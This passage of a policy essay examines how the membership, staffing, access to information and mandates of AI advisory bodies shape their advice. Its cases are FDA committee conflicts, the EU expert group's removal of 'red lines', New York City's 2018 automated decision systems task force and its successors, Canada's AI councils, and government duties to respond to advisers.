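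Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 and found mixed evidence that members' conflicts affected their votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings, as those with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to testify in favour of a drug, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. CSPI (2024), a consumer group, told the FDA that a small study had found no association between votes and weaker ties, the sort that create only an appearance of bias.

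Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest can leave a committee with less expertise. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy that the FDA hired, found that committee members with more expertise were more likely to hold waivers for financial conflicts. McComas and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, call this the "shared pool" dilemma, because government and industry want the same people. Many of the 92 FDA advisers they surveyed seemed more worried about colleagues without expertise than about colleagues with minor conflicts.

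Congress later tightened the rules so far that they effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and a co-author, 2019) found that the average expertise of members then dropped sharply and that votes for approval unexpectedly increased. It also found that the link between conflicts and votes for approval was weakly positive under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict and negative under a broader one. If the purpose of the law was to make committees tougher on drug companies, it seems to have failed.

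Industry money can also reach a committee through members who are supposed to balance the experts. FDA committees include a consumer representative and usually a patient representative. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022 in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026). At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies, and at 11% the group received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes.

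Conflicts of interest have become less common among voting members on at least some committees. On the FDA's gastrointestinal drugs committee, members with conflicts cast about 32% of votes in the late 1990s and 10% between 2016 and 2020, according to *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings*. But GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FDA still had not finalised its guidance on how to decide whether a financial conflict exists.

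The drug studies apply only partly to AI bodies, and the differences mostly make industry influence on AI advice more worrying. An AI company's chief executive has a far stronger interest in the company than a doctor with a consulting contract has in a drug maker. The reassuring result about members with ties to several companies may not carry over, because competing drug companies want opposite votes on the same drug, while competing AI companies may all want to avoid the same licensing rule or safety audit. Seating five rivals on an AI council would then add to the pressure in one direction, not cancel it out. Rivals might check each other better on questions where AI companies disagree, such as whether to restrict models that anyone can download.

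### Members' own opinion of their independence

Members see an advisory body most closely, and in the United States they have been very positive. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1998) describes a survey of 900 randomly selected members of federal committees, which received 607 usable replies. On questions about balance and independence, 85% to 93% gave favourable answers. About 90% agreed that their committee was fairly balanced in its points of view, 93% said they had the information they needed in all or most cases, and 92% said no official had ever asked the committee for advice that went against its general consensus.

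The survey answers are weak evidence that the committees were balanced, because the agencies had chosen the people who answered and nobody asked the people they had passed over. Members who share an outlook may sincerely think that their committee covers all reasonable opinions. They also might not notice capture. The survey asked whether officials had made improper requests, but a government that has picked sympathetic members and written a narrow mandate does not need to make any.

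The overall figures also include grant reviewers, who have little to do with policy. An AI council has more in common with the other committees than with a grant panel. Among members of those other committees, the share who said officials had never asked for advice based on inadequate data or analysis fell from 85% to 77%. 13% said officials had done so, and 10% did not know.

GAO later found a problem that its survey had missed. Federal conflict-of-interest rules apply to members who give advice on the government's behalf, but not to "representatives", who are appointed to express a group's views. Nazzaro told Congress on GAO's behalf, in *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, that some agencies had wrongly appointed most or all of their members as representatives. Members of such a committee could honestly report that it followed the rules, even though the main rule on conflicts did not apply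 to them.

Specific complaints are more informative than general satisfaction. The Norwegian academic who found a rewritten chapter described an event that someone could check against the drafts. But members who complain have their own motives, especially if they lost the argument. The best-known complaint about an AI advisory body is specific, and it came from a member with such motives.

### The European Union's High-Level Expert Group

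In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines for AI and recommend policies and investments. The Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) described them as representatives of academia, business and civil society. According to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*, there were about 500 applicants, and the group included people from Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and BMW.

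When members left, the Commission replaced them from a reserve list. Breton (2022), the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the final group of 50 had 23 members from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. According to *No red lines*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a German group that campaigns on automated decisions, industry had 26 seats including its lobby groups, and only four members were ethicists.

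In the EU, too, members' employers give an incomplete picture of their interests. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, a press investigation, reported that many of the experts who advised the EU, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. Breton said that members who had applied in a personal capacity declared their interests and that the Commission checked the declarations. For people who represented an organisation, he listed competence, experience and seniority as the selection criteria. As in the United States, a representative could have an obvious interest in the advice without breaking a rule.

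The dispute was over "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented European universities on the group, was assigned to draft them with Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando. Metzinger writes in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019) that their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI systems that people can no longer understand or control.

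By Metzinger's account, the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, first gently asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". Many industry members, and others who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines referred only to "critical concerns". Metzinger says three of the red lines were gone completely and the rest were weaker.

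Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations on the group, gave AlgorithmWatch a similar account. She said that industry members had played down the risks of AI, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. AlgorithmWatch also reported that a section on long-term risks was cut, in which Metzinger and others had warned about extremely intelligent systems. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. But Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is not an independent witness, because he had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use.

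Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to AlgorithmWatch. When the group finished its work, she praised a "diverse group of experts from industry and civil society" for its progress in a statement published by DIGITALEUROPE (2020), while admitting that the work had not always been simple. Breton defended the group's composition, saying that its two reports covered research, business, law and data protection as well as ethics, so the Commission needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors.

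Metzinger's account is credible on the main point, partly because he was already complaining before the guidelines came out. In slides for an event at the European Parliament that March, Metzinger (2019) wrote that the guidelines no longer had any non-negotiable red lines and were "strongly industry-dominated". Pachl, who came from a different organisation, also blamed industry, and the change in wording is documented. Their accounts are less useful for explaining why the other members agreed to the change. Some may have thought that an ethics document should not pretend to ban things, which only a law can do. Bergmann helped draft the red lines, which shows that industry members did not all want the same result.

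Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text in the world on the subject. Two years later, he told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea of competing through ethically trustworthy technology was exactly right.

Metzinger's more serious charge, made to university leaders and reported by Times Higher Education, was that companies cultivated ethical debates to postpone or avoid regulation. He still had reason to think so in early 2020, when the Commission's white paper on AI disappointed many members of the group. *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, which he wrote with Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the group, criticised the white paper's proposals and asked whether the ethicists had been a fig leaf. The introduction to the English version, Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, said that the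 Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

The law that followed does not fit the charge well. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it said the minimum requirements for high-risk AI came from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The guidelines call for human oversight, technical robustness, good data governance and transparency. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, makes all four binding for high-risk systems. Its preamble also lists the group's seven ethical principles as non-binding.

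The Act also restored some of the red lines. It bans certain forms of social scoring, and the group had recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals in its second report, two months after the guidelines. The Act does not ban autonomous weapons, because it does not cover military uses. Industry members probably weakened the guidelines, but they did not keep prohibitions out of the law. The Commission, Parliament and national governments could each restore what the advisers had removed.

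### Two American boards

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board with 22 members, to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport. Thirteen were company executives, ten of them from technology companies, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The other nine were three public officials, one academic (the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li), and five people from civil rights groups, think tanks and other nonprofits.

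The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology covers all of science, but its current members come mostly from the technology industry. The White House announced the first 13 in March 2026. Seven are founders or executives of large technology companies, namely Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Three are better known as investors or founders of start-ups, and two run nuclear energy companies. The other is John Martinis, a Nobel laureate in physics from the University of California, Santa Barbara, who also co-founded a quantum computing company.

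| Body | Companies and investors | Universities | Civil society and think tanks | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, final membership (50) | 23 (46%) | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Homeland Security board, April 2024 (22) | 13 (59%) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| President's Council, March 2026, without its co-chairs (13) | 12 (92%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Executives were also prominent on earlier American bodies, including the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. But the President's Council has no one from a consumer, labour or civil rights group to disagree with its executives. A council with these members is unlikely to recommend strict limits on AI companies, and the president who chose them presumably knew that. Government and industry may want the same advice, in which case neither has to capture the other.

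The Homeland Security board shows why counting the seats companies hold cannot prove capture. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, on what AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators should each do to keep AI safe. The framework was voluntary, as the companies probably wanted. But the department had little power to impose binding rules on AI developers, so a board of academics might also have produced a voluntary framework. In January 2025, after the change of president, the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including this board, despite the powerful executives on it.

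### Telling expertise from capture

The case for industry members rests on knowledge and cooperation. Companies know unpublished details about their AI systems, including how the systems fail and what it costs to test them. An advisory body without this knowledge may recommend a test that doesn't work. People who have helped write a rule may also be more willing to follow it. Christensen and Hesstvedt describe this as a long-standing argument for consulting interest groups, which may accept a decision against them more easily if they have had a say.

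Neither argument requires giving companies a large share of the seats. An advisory body can question company engineers as witnesses and leave the drafting to others. Their testimony will probably favour their employers, as it did among the public speakers at FDA meetings, but everyone will know whom they work for. Witnesses can still withhold what they know, though a legal right to demand information would help with that more than an extra seat would. A company may also cooperate less if it has no part in the decision.

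When companies have seats, drafts are the most useful evidence of whether advice has been captured. If a member from industry asks for a change, the others can ask for a reason that someone outside the industry could check. An independent laboratory can check a complaint that a test gives a different answer each time, but the objection that "red lines" sounds too negative is a preference. On the evidence available, the removal of that phrase from the European guidelines looks more like influence than expertise. The argument over autonomous weapons is less clear, because the EU's limited authority over defence is a respectable reason for leaving them out.

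Another test is whether members ever advise against their own interests. Pham-Kanter was able to compare how members with different ties voted on the same drug. Most AI bodies aim for consensus, so researchers can't make that comparison unless the bodies publish individual votes or dissenting opinions. AI executives supporting costly safety audits would be good evidence of independent judgement, although a large company might also support them because smaller competitors couldn't afford them.

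Later events can also help show whether advice was captured. If industry members said that a safeguard was impossible and companies adopted it a year later, their advice was wrong in a way that suited them. One such error could be an honest mistake, but a series of errors that all favour the same companies would be hard to explain as chance.

AI bodies could copy a compromise from the FDA, whose drug committees include an industry representative who takes part in the discussion but cannot vote. This lets the committee draw on industry knowledge while making the representative's interest obvious. It would be less effective on a body that writes a report by consensus, where the person who drafts a paragraph may have more influence than the people who later approve it.

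## Staff and access to information

Advisers with no conflicts of interest can still write a poor report if they can't find out how a government or company uses AI. To find out, they need staff, technical skill, time, money, and a right to see systems and documents.

Members of an advisory body usually have other jobs, so staff do most of the reading and drafting between meetings. If the government lends those staff, its own officials may write the assessment of its work, as Norwegian civil servants have sometimes done. Advisers without technical skill have to accept what agencies and suppliers tell them about a system. Advisers who run short of time will probably drop the questions that need investigation and keep the ones they can answer from what they already know. A body with no money for staff or outside tests may take help from whoever offers it.

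Advisory councils can have different levels of access to information. Suppose a city uses software to predict which children are at risk of abuse. Advisers with only a list of the city's systems would know that the software exists. If they also had its documentation, they would know what it predicts and what data it uses. With records of past predictions and of what happened to the children, they could check whether the software makes more mistakes about poor families. If they could run the software themselves, they could change one fact about a family and see whether the prediction changes.

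If software learned its patterns from past cases, its source code, the instructions that programmers write, may show how they trained it but not what it learned.

Advisers without staff or access to information can recommend that systems be fair and transparent, but they can't say which systems are unfair or what to change.

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce hired its own AI researchers in 2023, and the US Congress once had a permanent staff of analysts in its Office of Technology Assessment. New York City's task force on automated decisions had no such staff, and its members and critics documented the consequences in unusual detail.

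### How a disclosure bill became a task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on the automated systems that city agencies used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. The bill would have required agencies to publish the systems' source code and let the public test them. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), Vacca had been unable to answer constituents' questions about decisions these systems produced.

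City officials objected to the bill at a hearing that October. They doubted that it was workable, feared that publishing code would create security risks and help people game the systems, and worried about breaking contracts with suppliers. Greyerbiehl (2020) describes these objections in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, an account for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group.

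A later draft dropped the source code requirement and instead required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in use, with its purpose, and either a plan for releasing technical information or an explanation of why the city couldn't. It also created a task force to recommend further rules. On 7 December councillors removed all the disclosure requirements and kept only the task force. The Council passed the bill 47–0 four days later, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

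This was displacement, because the city got an advisory body instead of the binding rule that Vacca had proposed. The original rule may not have passed, since the mayor's officials opposed it and Vacca, who was in his last term, hoped partly to raise awareness. But the middle draft shows that the council did not have to choose between a list and a task force. By deleting the list, councillors also removed the information that the task force would need most.

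The law required the task force to recommend how to identify the systems that needed oversight, how people could get an explanation of a decision, and how the city could detect systems that disproportionately affected people of a particular race, sex, age or other protected group. The task force also had to propose a remedy for people those systems harmed, propose a way to inform the public, and consider whether the city could archive old systems.

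Local Law 49 provided no staff or budget for this work. The mayor chose the members and the chair, and could keep members out of meetings that might reveal proprietary information or interfere with policing. The law also did not require the city to disclose information if doing so would break another law, endanger public safety or expose trade secrets. These exceptions could justify withholding many technical details, but the law did not prohibit the city from giving its own advisers a list.

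### The members and the people who ran it

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had 17 members and three co-chairs, all of them volunteers with other jobs. Eleven members came from outside city government, including the computer scientists Jeannette Wing of Columbia and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, several civil rights advocates, and the head of a trade group for New York's technology companies. The other six worked for agencies that might use such systems, including the police and the child protection agency.

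The three co-chairs were also city officials, from the Mayor's Office of Operations, the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics and the Commission on Human Rights. In total, nine of the 20 people on the task force worked for the government they were studying. City employees organised the meetings, did research and interviewed members for their views.

Greyerbiehl writes, citing a press report, that officials presented task force members with agendas, plans and wording that were already settled. Early on, the Jain Family Foundation, a private organisation, also supplied draft wording and policy documents for members to ratify. Members objected, and the arrangement ended. A task force with its own budget would have had less reason to accept drafts from a private foundation.

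Several members had the technical skill to examine a machine-learning system, but the city did not show them one. Members also had to spend time explaining their fields to each other, because the lawyers, campaigners and computer scientists did not share a vocabulary for the subject.

### The dispute over the list

Members from outside government repeatedly asked which automated systems the city used. In April 2019, 11 months after the mayor appointed the task force, its chair told a Council hearing that the city did not plan to produce a list for the members or the public. The co-chairs also admitted that the task force had not reviewed any city system. At the hearing, a member from outside government said that the task force needed information about the systems to do what the law required, and asked the Council to help get it.

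Other people were trying to get the same information. A few days earlier, the city's comptroller, its elected financial watchdog, had written to the co-chairs with questions about eight types of system. A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute published its own chart of systems in New York, compiled from news reports and public documents. Meredith Whittaker, one of the institute's founders, sat on the task force.

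The lack of a list also affected the public meetings. The first public forum took place on 30 April, almost a year into the work. When people in the audience asked whether the final report would discuss real examples from New York, members from outside government said they were still arguing with the city over access.

The city eventually set up a legal review and let members see four examples, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments. In the final report, members said they had been divided. Some had strongly believed that they needed to examine systems already in use. Others had doubted that they could identify systems under the law's broad definition, or see them without breaching privacy, security or commercial restrictions.

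Those restrictions are a reasonable objection to publishing the details of, say, a fraud detection system, since cheats could use them, but a weak one to giving 17 appointed advisers a list of names and purposes. The city now publishes much more than that every year.

In May 2018, the month the mayor appointed the task force, the child protection agency began using a machine-learning tool that predicts which children under investigation are most likely to suffer severe harm. The agency had a seat on the task force, but its tool was not among the four examples that members reviewed.

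### The quarrel over definitions

For much of the first year, members argued about what an automated decision system was. Local Law 49 defined one as any computerised implementation of an algorithm "used to make or assist in making decisions". Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet that adds up a column, if an official acts on the total.

Some members thought such a broad definition would make the important systems hard to find among thousands of trivial ones. Whittaker and other members from outside government wanted to keep it broad. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps for AI regulation* quotes a statement in which Whittaker argued that whether a tool counts should depend on how an agency uses it. A spreadsheet that tracks office supplies is harmless, but if an agency uses one to decide who qualifies for benefits, families could lose their benefits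 because of an error in a formula.

Both sides had a point, and a list of real systems would have made the argument easier to settle. Members could have gone through 50 of them, asked which ones needed oversight, and perhaps drawn a definition from the answers. Without examples, they had to imagine what each definition would include.

Greyerbiehl points out that an outside coalition of advocates and researchers had agreed on a definition within weeks. That comparison is a little unfair to the task force, because the coalition's members already broadly agreed with each other and did not have to satisfy the police department.

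The task force never agreed on a new definition. It proposed instead that the city rank systems as high, medium or low priority, based on whether they use personal data, how easily someone can explain them, and how badly they could affect a person's liberty or finances. This is a sensible way to decide what to examine first, but members did not write the ranking rules. They concluded that this would take more time and that the rules would vary between agencies.

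### The report, the shadow report and the city's defence

Mayor Bill de Blasio released the task force's report on 19 November 2019. Members had collected more than 400 suggestions and kept those they could agree on. Their main proposal was a central office, which they called an "Organizational Structure". It would have enough staff and money to guide agencies, develop methods for detecting discriminatory systems, and run a website where people could ask about decisions. Agencies would report their highest-priority systems to this office.

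The report is vague where members disagreed or lacked information. Some wanted the central office to have enforcement powers, but others did not, so the report recommends none. Members admitted that consensus sometimes meant choosing "more generalized recommendations" over specific ones. They mostly listed difficulties with archiving, which the law required them to consider.

Officials and campaigners would probably have disagreed about enforcement even after examining every system in the city, because that argument was about how much power agencies should give up. But better access would have helped with the questions about discrimination. The report recommends that agencies compare outcomes and error rates between groups, which is good but standard textbook advice. It does not identify a New York system that makes more errors about one group than another. It names the four departments whose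 systems members reviewed, but does not name the systems or describe anything members learned from them.

Laura Feyer, a spokesperson for the city, defended the report to MuckRock, a nonprofit news site that specialises in public records. She said that the task force was the first of its kind in the country, that members had reviewed specific examples, and that they had reached "an overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations". Members did agree on a central office, but Greyerbiehl replied, in effect, that the idea had not required a task force.

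Richardson's shadow report, which AI Now published in December 2019, is mainly a record of the process, with alternative recommendations. Its contributors wrote it before seeing the official report, so it doesn't assess the task force's final proposals.

The critics were themselves involved in the process. Richardson had testified about the bill and the task force, AI Now's co-founder was a frustrated member, and advocates had unsuccessfully recommended the founder of Greyerbiehl's organisation for membership. But official sources support their central complaint. The co-chairs told the Council that there would be no list and that members had reviewed no systems, and the official report confirms that members fought over access.

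### What the city has now

On the day the report came out, de Blasio signed an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer in the Mayor's Office of Operations. Three months later, Greyerbiehl noted that the post had no budget yet and no guaranteed way to get a complete list of systems. In 2022, under the next mayor, Eric Adams, the city cut the post and gave its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

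The reporting law has lasted longer. A week after the task force's report, Council member Peter Koo introduced a bill to make agencies report their systems every year, which became Local Law 35. Koo had chaired the technology committee when it questioned the co-chairs that spring, so the dispute over the list probably did more than the report to produce the bill.

The law also avoids the dispute over definitions. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) explains that agencies must report a tool only if it uses machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method, helps to make decisions, and materially affects the public. This excludes ordinary spreadsheets, and presumably also those used to decide who gets benefits, which Whittaker wanted to include.

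Agencies reported 31 tools for 2022, 46 for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 86 for 2025. The 2025 figure came from 19 agencies, while another 39 took part and reported none. The 56% increase in 2025 could mean that agencies are using more AI, reporting it more honestly, or both. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the agencies decide what to report.

The entry for the child protection tool shows how much a reader can learn from a good description. The agency investigates about 50,000 cases a year and has enough staff to give about 3,000 of them an extra quality check. It uses the tool, which it trained on closed investigations from 2012 to 2022, to select those cases. The agency says that neither investigators nor the staff doing the extra checks see the scores, and that the tool does not influence decisions about a family's services beyond selecting the case for review.

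City & State reports that an algorithm at the same agency, apparently this one, has been criticised for using neighbourhood, family size and other factors that correlate with poverty. The entry doesn't give error rates for different groups, so finding out whether the tool unfairly singles out poor families would require examining the agency's data.

State auditors have found the same weakness across the city. In an audit covering January 2019 to November 2022, which includes the algorithms officer's entire tenure, they found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. In an August 2026 follow-up, they found that the city had only "partially implemented" each of their three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory of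 its AI tools and that some of its risk assessments were voluntary.

The New York City Council has now created an Office of Algorithmic Accountability with stronger powers. *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), a page on the bill-tracking site intro.nyc, describes an office that assesses tools before agencies use them, takes complaints from the public and carries out "corrective action". The city's technology office had warned that such an office might unintentionally dismantle the technology office's existing work, according to a transcript from citymeetings.nyc (2024). The Council passed the bill 48–0 in November 2025 with two related bills, and intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* (2025) lists all three as enacted.

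| Successor | What it can do | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms officer (2019) | Nothing | The city cut the post in 2022 |
| Annual reporting (Local Law 35) | Makes agencies list their tools, without an independent check | 86 tools reported for 2025 |
| Office of Algorithmic Accountability (Local Law 188 of 2025) | Assess tools before use, take complaints, order or arrange corrections | Due by June; six posts in the budget, but no announced opening |
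| Standards for agencies (Local Law 193 of 2025) | Makes the new office set minimum standards for agencies' AI | Depends on the new office |
| Public list (Local Law 195 of 2025) | Makes the new office publish the AI systems it has assessed | Depends on the new office |

The new office closely resembles the one the task force recommended in 2019, but it has the corrective powers that the task force's members couldn't agree on. The task force may deserve some credit for the idea, but not much for the law, which a different Council passed six years later, when the officer's post no longer existed and state auditors had criticised the city in their first audit.

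The task force also delayed oversight. More than eight years passed between Vacca's bill and the law creating an office to examine city systems. The 2017 bill might have failed, but the city could clearly have produced the list in its middle draft sooner, since agencies have published something similar for years.

The six employees would be the first with a legal duty to assess these systems before use, but six may not be enough. Agencies added 31 tools to the public list in one year, and each assessment could require data from the agency, interviews with its staff and technical tests. "Without real staff, oversight becomes a slogan," Jennifer Gutiérrez, the Council member who sponsored the bill, told City & State.

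The Council is still ordering studies. Local Law 25 of 2026 requires the technology department to examine how algorithmic tools affect city employees, according to the New York City Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026). This time, permanent officials will do the work instead of volunteers. But their report is due three months after they finish the study, and the law sets no date for finishing it.

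### Canada's councils

Canada has created an advisory body with some of the same features. On 2 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence with 13 listed members, including one who sits on it because of another position he holds. The council will advise on the government's AI strategy, including how to speed up adoption, build large Canadian companies and make AI safer, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

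Like New York's task force, the council has technical skill and will rely on government staff. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and the computer scientist Sanja Fidler. Its staff will be a "small team" in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Ministers and their departments remain responsible for all decisions.

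A team in the Privy Council Office has an advantage over one in an ordinary ministry because it works for the prime minister, which gives other departments a reason to answer its questions. But New York's co-chairs also worked close to the head of government, and the city still didn't give members a list. Being near a leader helps advisers get information when the leader wants them to have it. Otherwise they need a legal right to it, and Carney's announcement does not mention one.

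The council will have even less leverage over companies than over departments. Departments can at least show it how they use AI, but to learn how a private AI system failed in testing, the council would have to ask the developer. The members most likely to know might be those with ties to the industry.

The council's members can draw on their own experience to give useful advice on attracting investment or training researchers. They would need access to much more information to judge whether a particular AI system is safe enough for a hospital or a tax office to use.

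Canada had tried two other arrangements. In 2019 it appointed an Advisory Council on AI, which Bengio co-chaired, to advise the minister responsible for innovation. In autumn 2025 it appointed an AI Strategy Task Force and gave its members about a month to consult people they knew and send in ideas for a new national strategy. The members had enough time to write down what they already thought, but far too little to hire staff, negotiate access to an AI system and test it.

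The government launched AI for All, the strategy the task force advised on, in June 2026. The launch doesn't show how much of the advice ministers used, or whether the strategy would have been different without it. The link between the 2019 council and the new one is clearer, because Bengio has sat on both. He can bring what he learned from the first, but one member's memory is a poor substitute for staff who stay on between councils and keep the records.

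## Mandates, deadlines and the duty to respond

A government can shape an advisory body's results before the members first meet, through the wording of their question, the deadlines it sets and any duty to respond to their report.

Jordan Tama found that commissions with narrow mandates do better at getting their advice adopted. A broad question such as "What are the risks and opportunities of AI?" may produce a good survey of the subject, but a minister can welcome it without acting on it. A narrow question, such as "Should companies have to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours, and to which office?", produces a recommendation that someone can accept or reject. The main danger is that the founders can build the answer into the question, as in the Norwegian mandate that all but told a commission to propose cuts.

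A deadline is most useful when it falls shortly before a decision. A report that arrives a month after a budget may have to wait a year to influence the next one. An end date stops a council from continuing without a purpose, but it also leaves nobody to ask what the government did with the advice.

The rules that apply while the advisers are working also affect the result. If the government bans an activity until the report arrives, people who want to do it will press for a quick report. AI companies can usually carry on as before while a task force studies them, so they have little reason to hurry it.

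### Degrees of obligation

Governments have accepted very different obligations to answer their advisers.

| Obligation | Example | What the government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | UK public inquiries | Ignore the report |
| A promised reply | The UK government's undertaking to answer parliamentary select committees, normally within two months | Reply late or vaguely, at some political cost |
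| A legal duty to reply by a date | The UK Climate Change Committee's annual progress reports | Reply on time and leave its policy alone |
| A legal duty to act or explain by a date | The US human-subjects commission of 1974 to 1978 | Refuse and publish its reasons, or agree and then act slowly |
| Advice takes effect unless someone rejects it | US military base closures | Reject the whole list |

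The recommendations on military base closures barely count as advice. Members of Congress had protected bases in their own districts, so under a 1990 law an independent commission drew up a list of closures, which the president had to accept or reject as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted within 45 days to stop them. All four lists between 1991 and 2005 took effect. This works for closures because each item on the list is already a complete decision, but if a commission recommended regulating high-risk AI, someone would still have to write the rule.

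### The human-subjects commission

The strongest case for a duty to respond comes from American medical research. In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years observing Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. The panel that reviewed the study proposed a permanent federal board to regulate research on people, and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill to create one. Kennedy settled for a temporary advisory commission after the health department agreed to issue its own regulations.

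The commission therefore began as displacement, but Congress gave it unusually strong terms. The National Research Act of 1974 created the 11-member National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Exactly five members had to have done research on human subjects, so researchers were always in the minority.

Congress also required the members to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people, and to recommend rules for particular groups, including children, prisoners and people in mental institutions. They had four months to report on research involving fetuses. Until they reported, the health secretary could not fund most research on living fetuses, which gave scientists a reason to want the report on time.

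Within 60 days of receiving a recommendation, the secretary had to publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and invite comments. Within 180 days of publication, he had to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate. If he decided that it was not, he had to publish that decision and his reasons. Otherwise, he had to act as quickly as feasible.

A recommendation was supposed to get a decision within 240 days. But the Act set no deadline for finishing the resulting rule, and the delays varied greatly.

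| Subject of the recommendations | Commission's report | Final federal rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetuses | May 1975 | August 1975 | 3 months |
| Prisoners | October 1976 | November 1978 | 25 months |
| Children | September 1977 | March 1983 | 66 months |
| People in mental institutions | February 1978 | None | The department proposed a rule in November 1978 and never finished it |
| Ethics review boards | September 1978 | January 1981 | 28 months |

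The rule on fetuses was by far the fastest of the five, and the only one scientists were waiting for under a ban. The rule for people in mental institutions shows the main gap in a duty to act or explain. The department never rejected the commission's advice, so it never had to publish reasons for rejecting it.

The commission's most famous document is the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out three principles for research on people. Respect for persons requires informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh the risks to their subjects against the benefits. Justice requires a fair choice of subjects, so that poor or captive people do not bear the risks of research that mostly helps others. The report listed no specific actions, and the commission asked the department to adopt it as policy. Fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted a common version of the department's core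 rules, known as the Common Rule, in 1991.

The duty to respond was one of several reasons for this success. The Tuskegee study had caused a scandal, and the department already had staff who wrote research rules. It also paid for much of the research, so it could enforce a rule by withholding grants. Few governments have similar power over AI companies, although they can set conditions when they buy AI systems.

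Congress also acted without waiting for the commission. The same Act required institutions applying for certain federal research grants to have a board to review the ethics of their studies. The commission then spent four years working out what those boards should do and how to protect particular groups. Governments could likewise require oversight of AI first and have an advisory council work out the details afterward.

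Letting an advisory body lapse can block decisions for years if a rule still requires its review. The 1975 rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any proposal for research on in vitro fertilisation before the department could fund it. The department let that board lapse in 1980, but the requirement remained, so the department could not fund any such research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

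### Answering the same advisers every year

The UK's Climate Change Committee can follow up on its advice because it is permanent and has its own staff. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, it reports to Parliament by 30 June each year on progress in cutting emissions, and the government must respond by 15 October. If ministers promise a policy in one response and fail to deliver it, the committee can point this out the following June.

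Ministers have a stronger duty when they set a carbon budget, which is a legal limit on the country's emissions over five years. They must get the committee's advice first. If they choose a different limit from the one it recommends, they must publish their reasons. They set each of the first six budgets at the level the committee recommended.

A government can comply fully with a duty to respond and still do too little. Governments have been much better at accepting the limits than at adopting policies to meet them. In its 2024 progress report, the committee found credible plans for only a third of the emissions cuts needed to reach the 2030 target. The High Court ruled the government's climate plans unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024, but under separate duties in the Act to prepare policies and report on them.

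An AI committee with similar terms could report every year on figures such as how many advanced models the government had tested before release and how many serious incidents companies had reported. These figures would be less clear-cut than tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the committee would probably need new measures every few years as the technology changed. But ministers would know that the same advisers would report again in a year.

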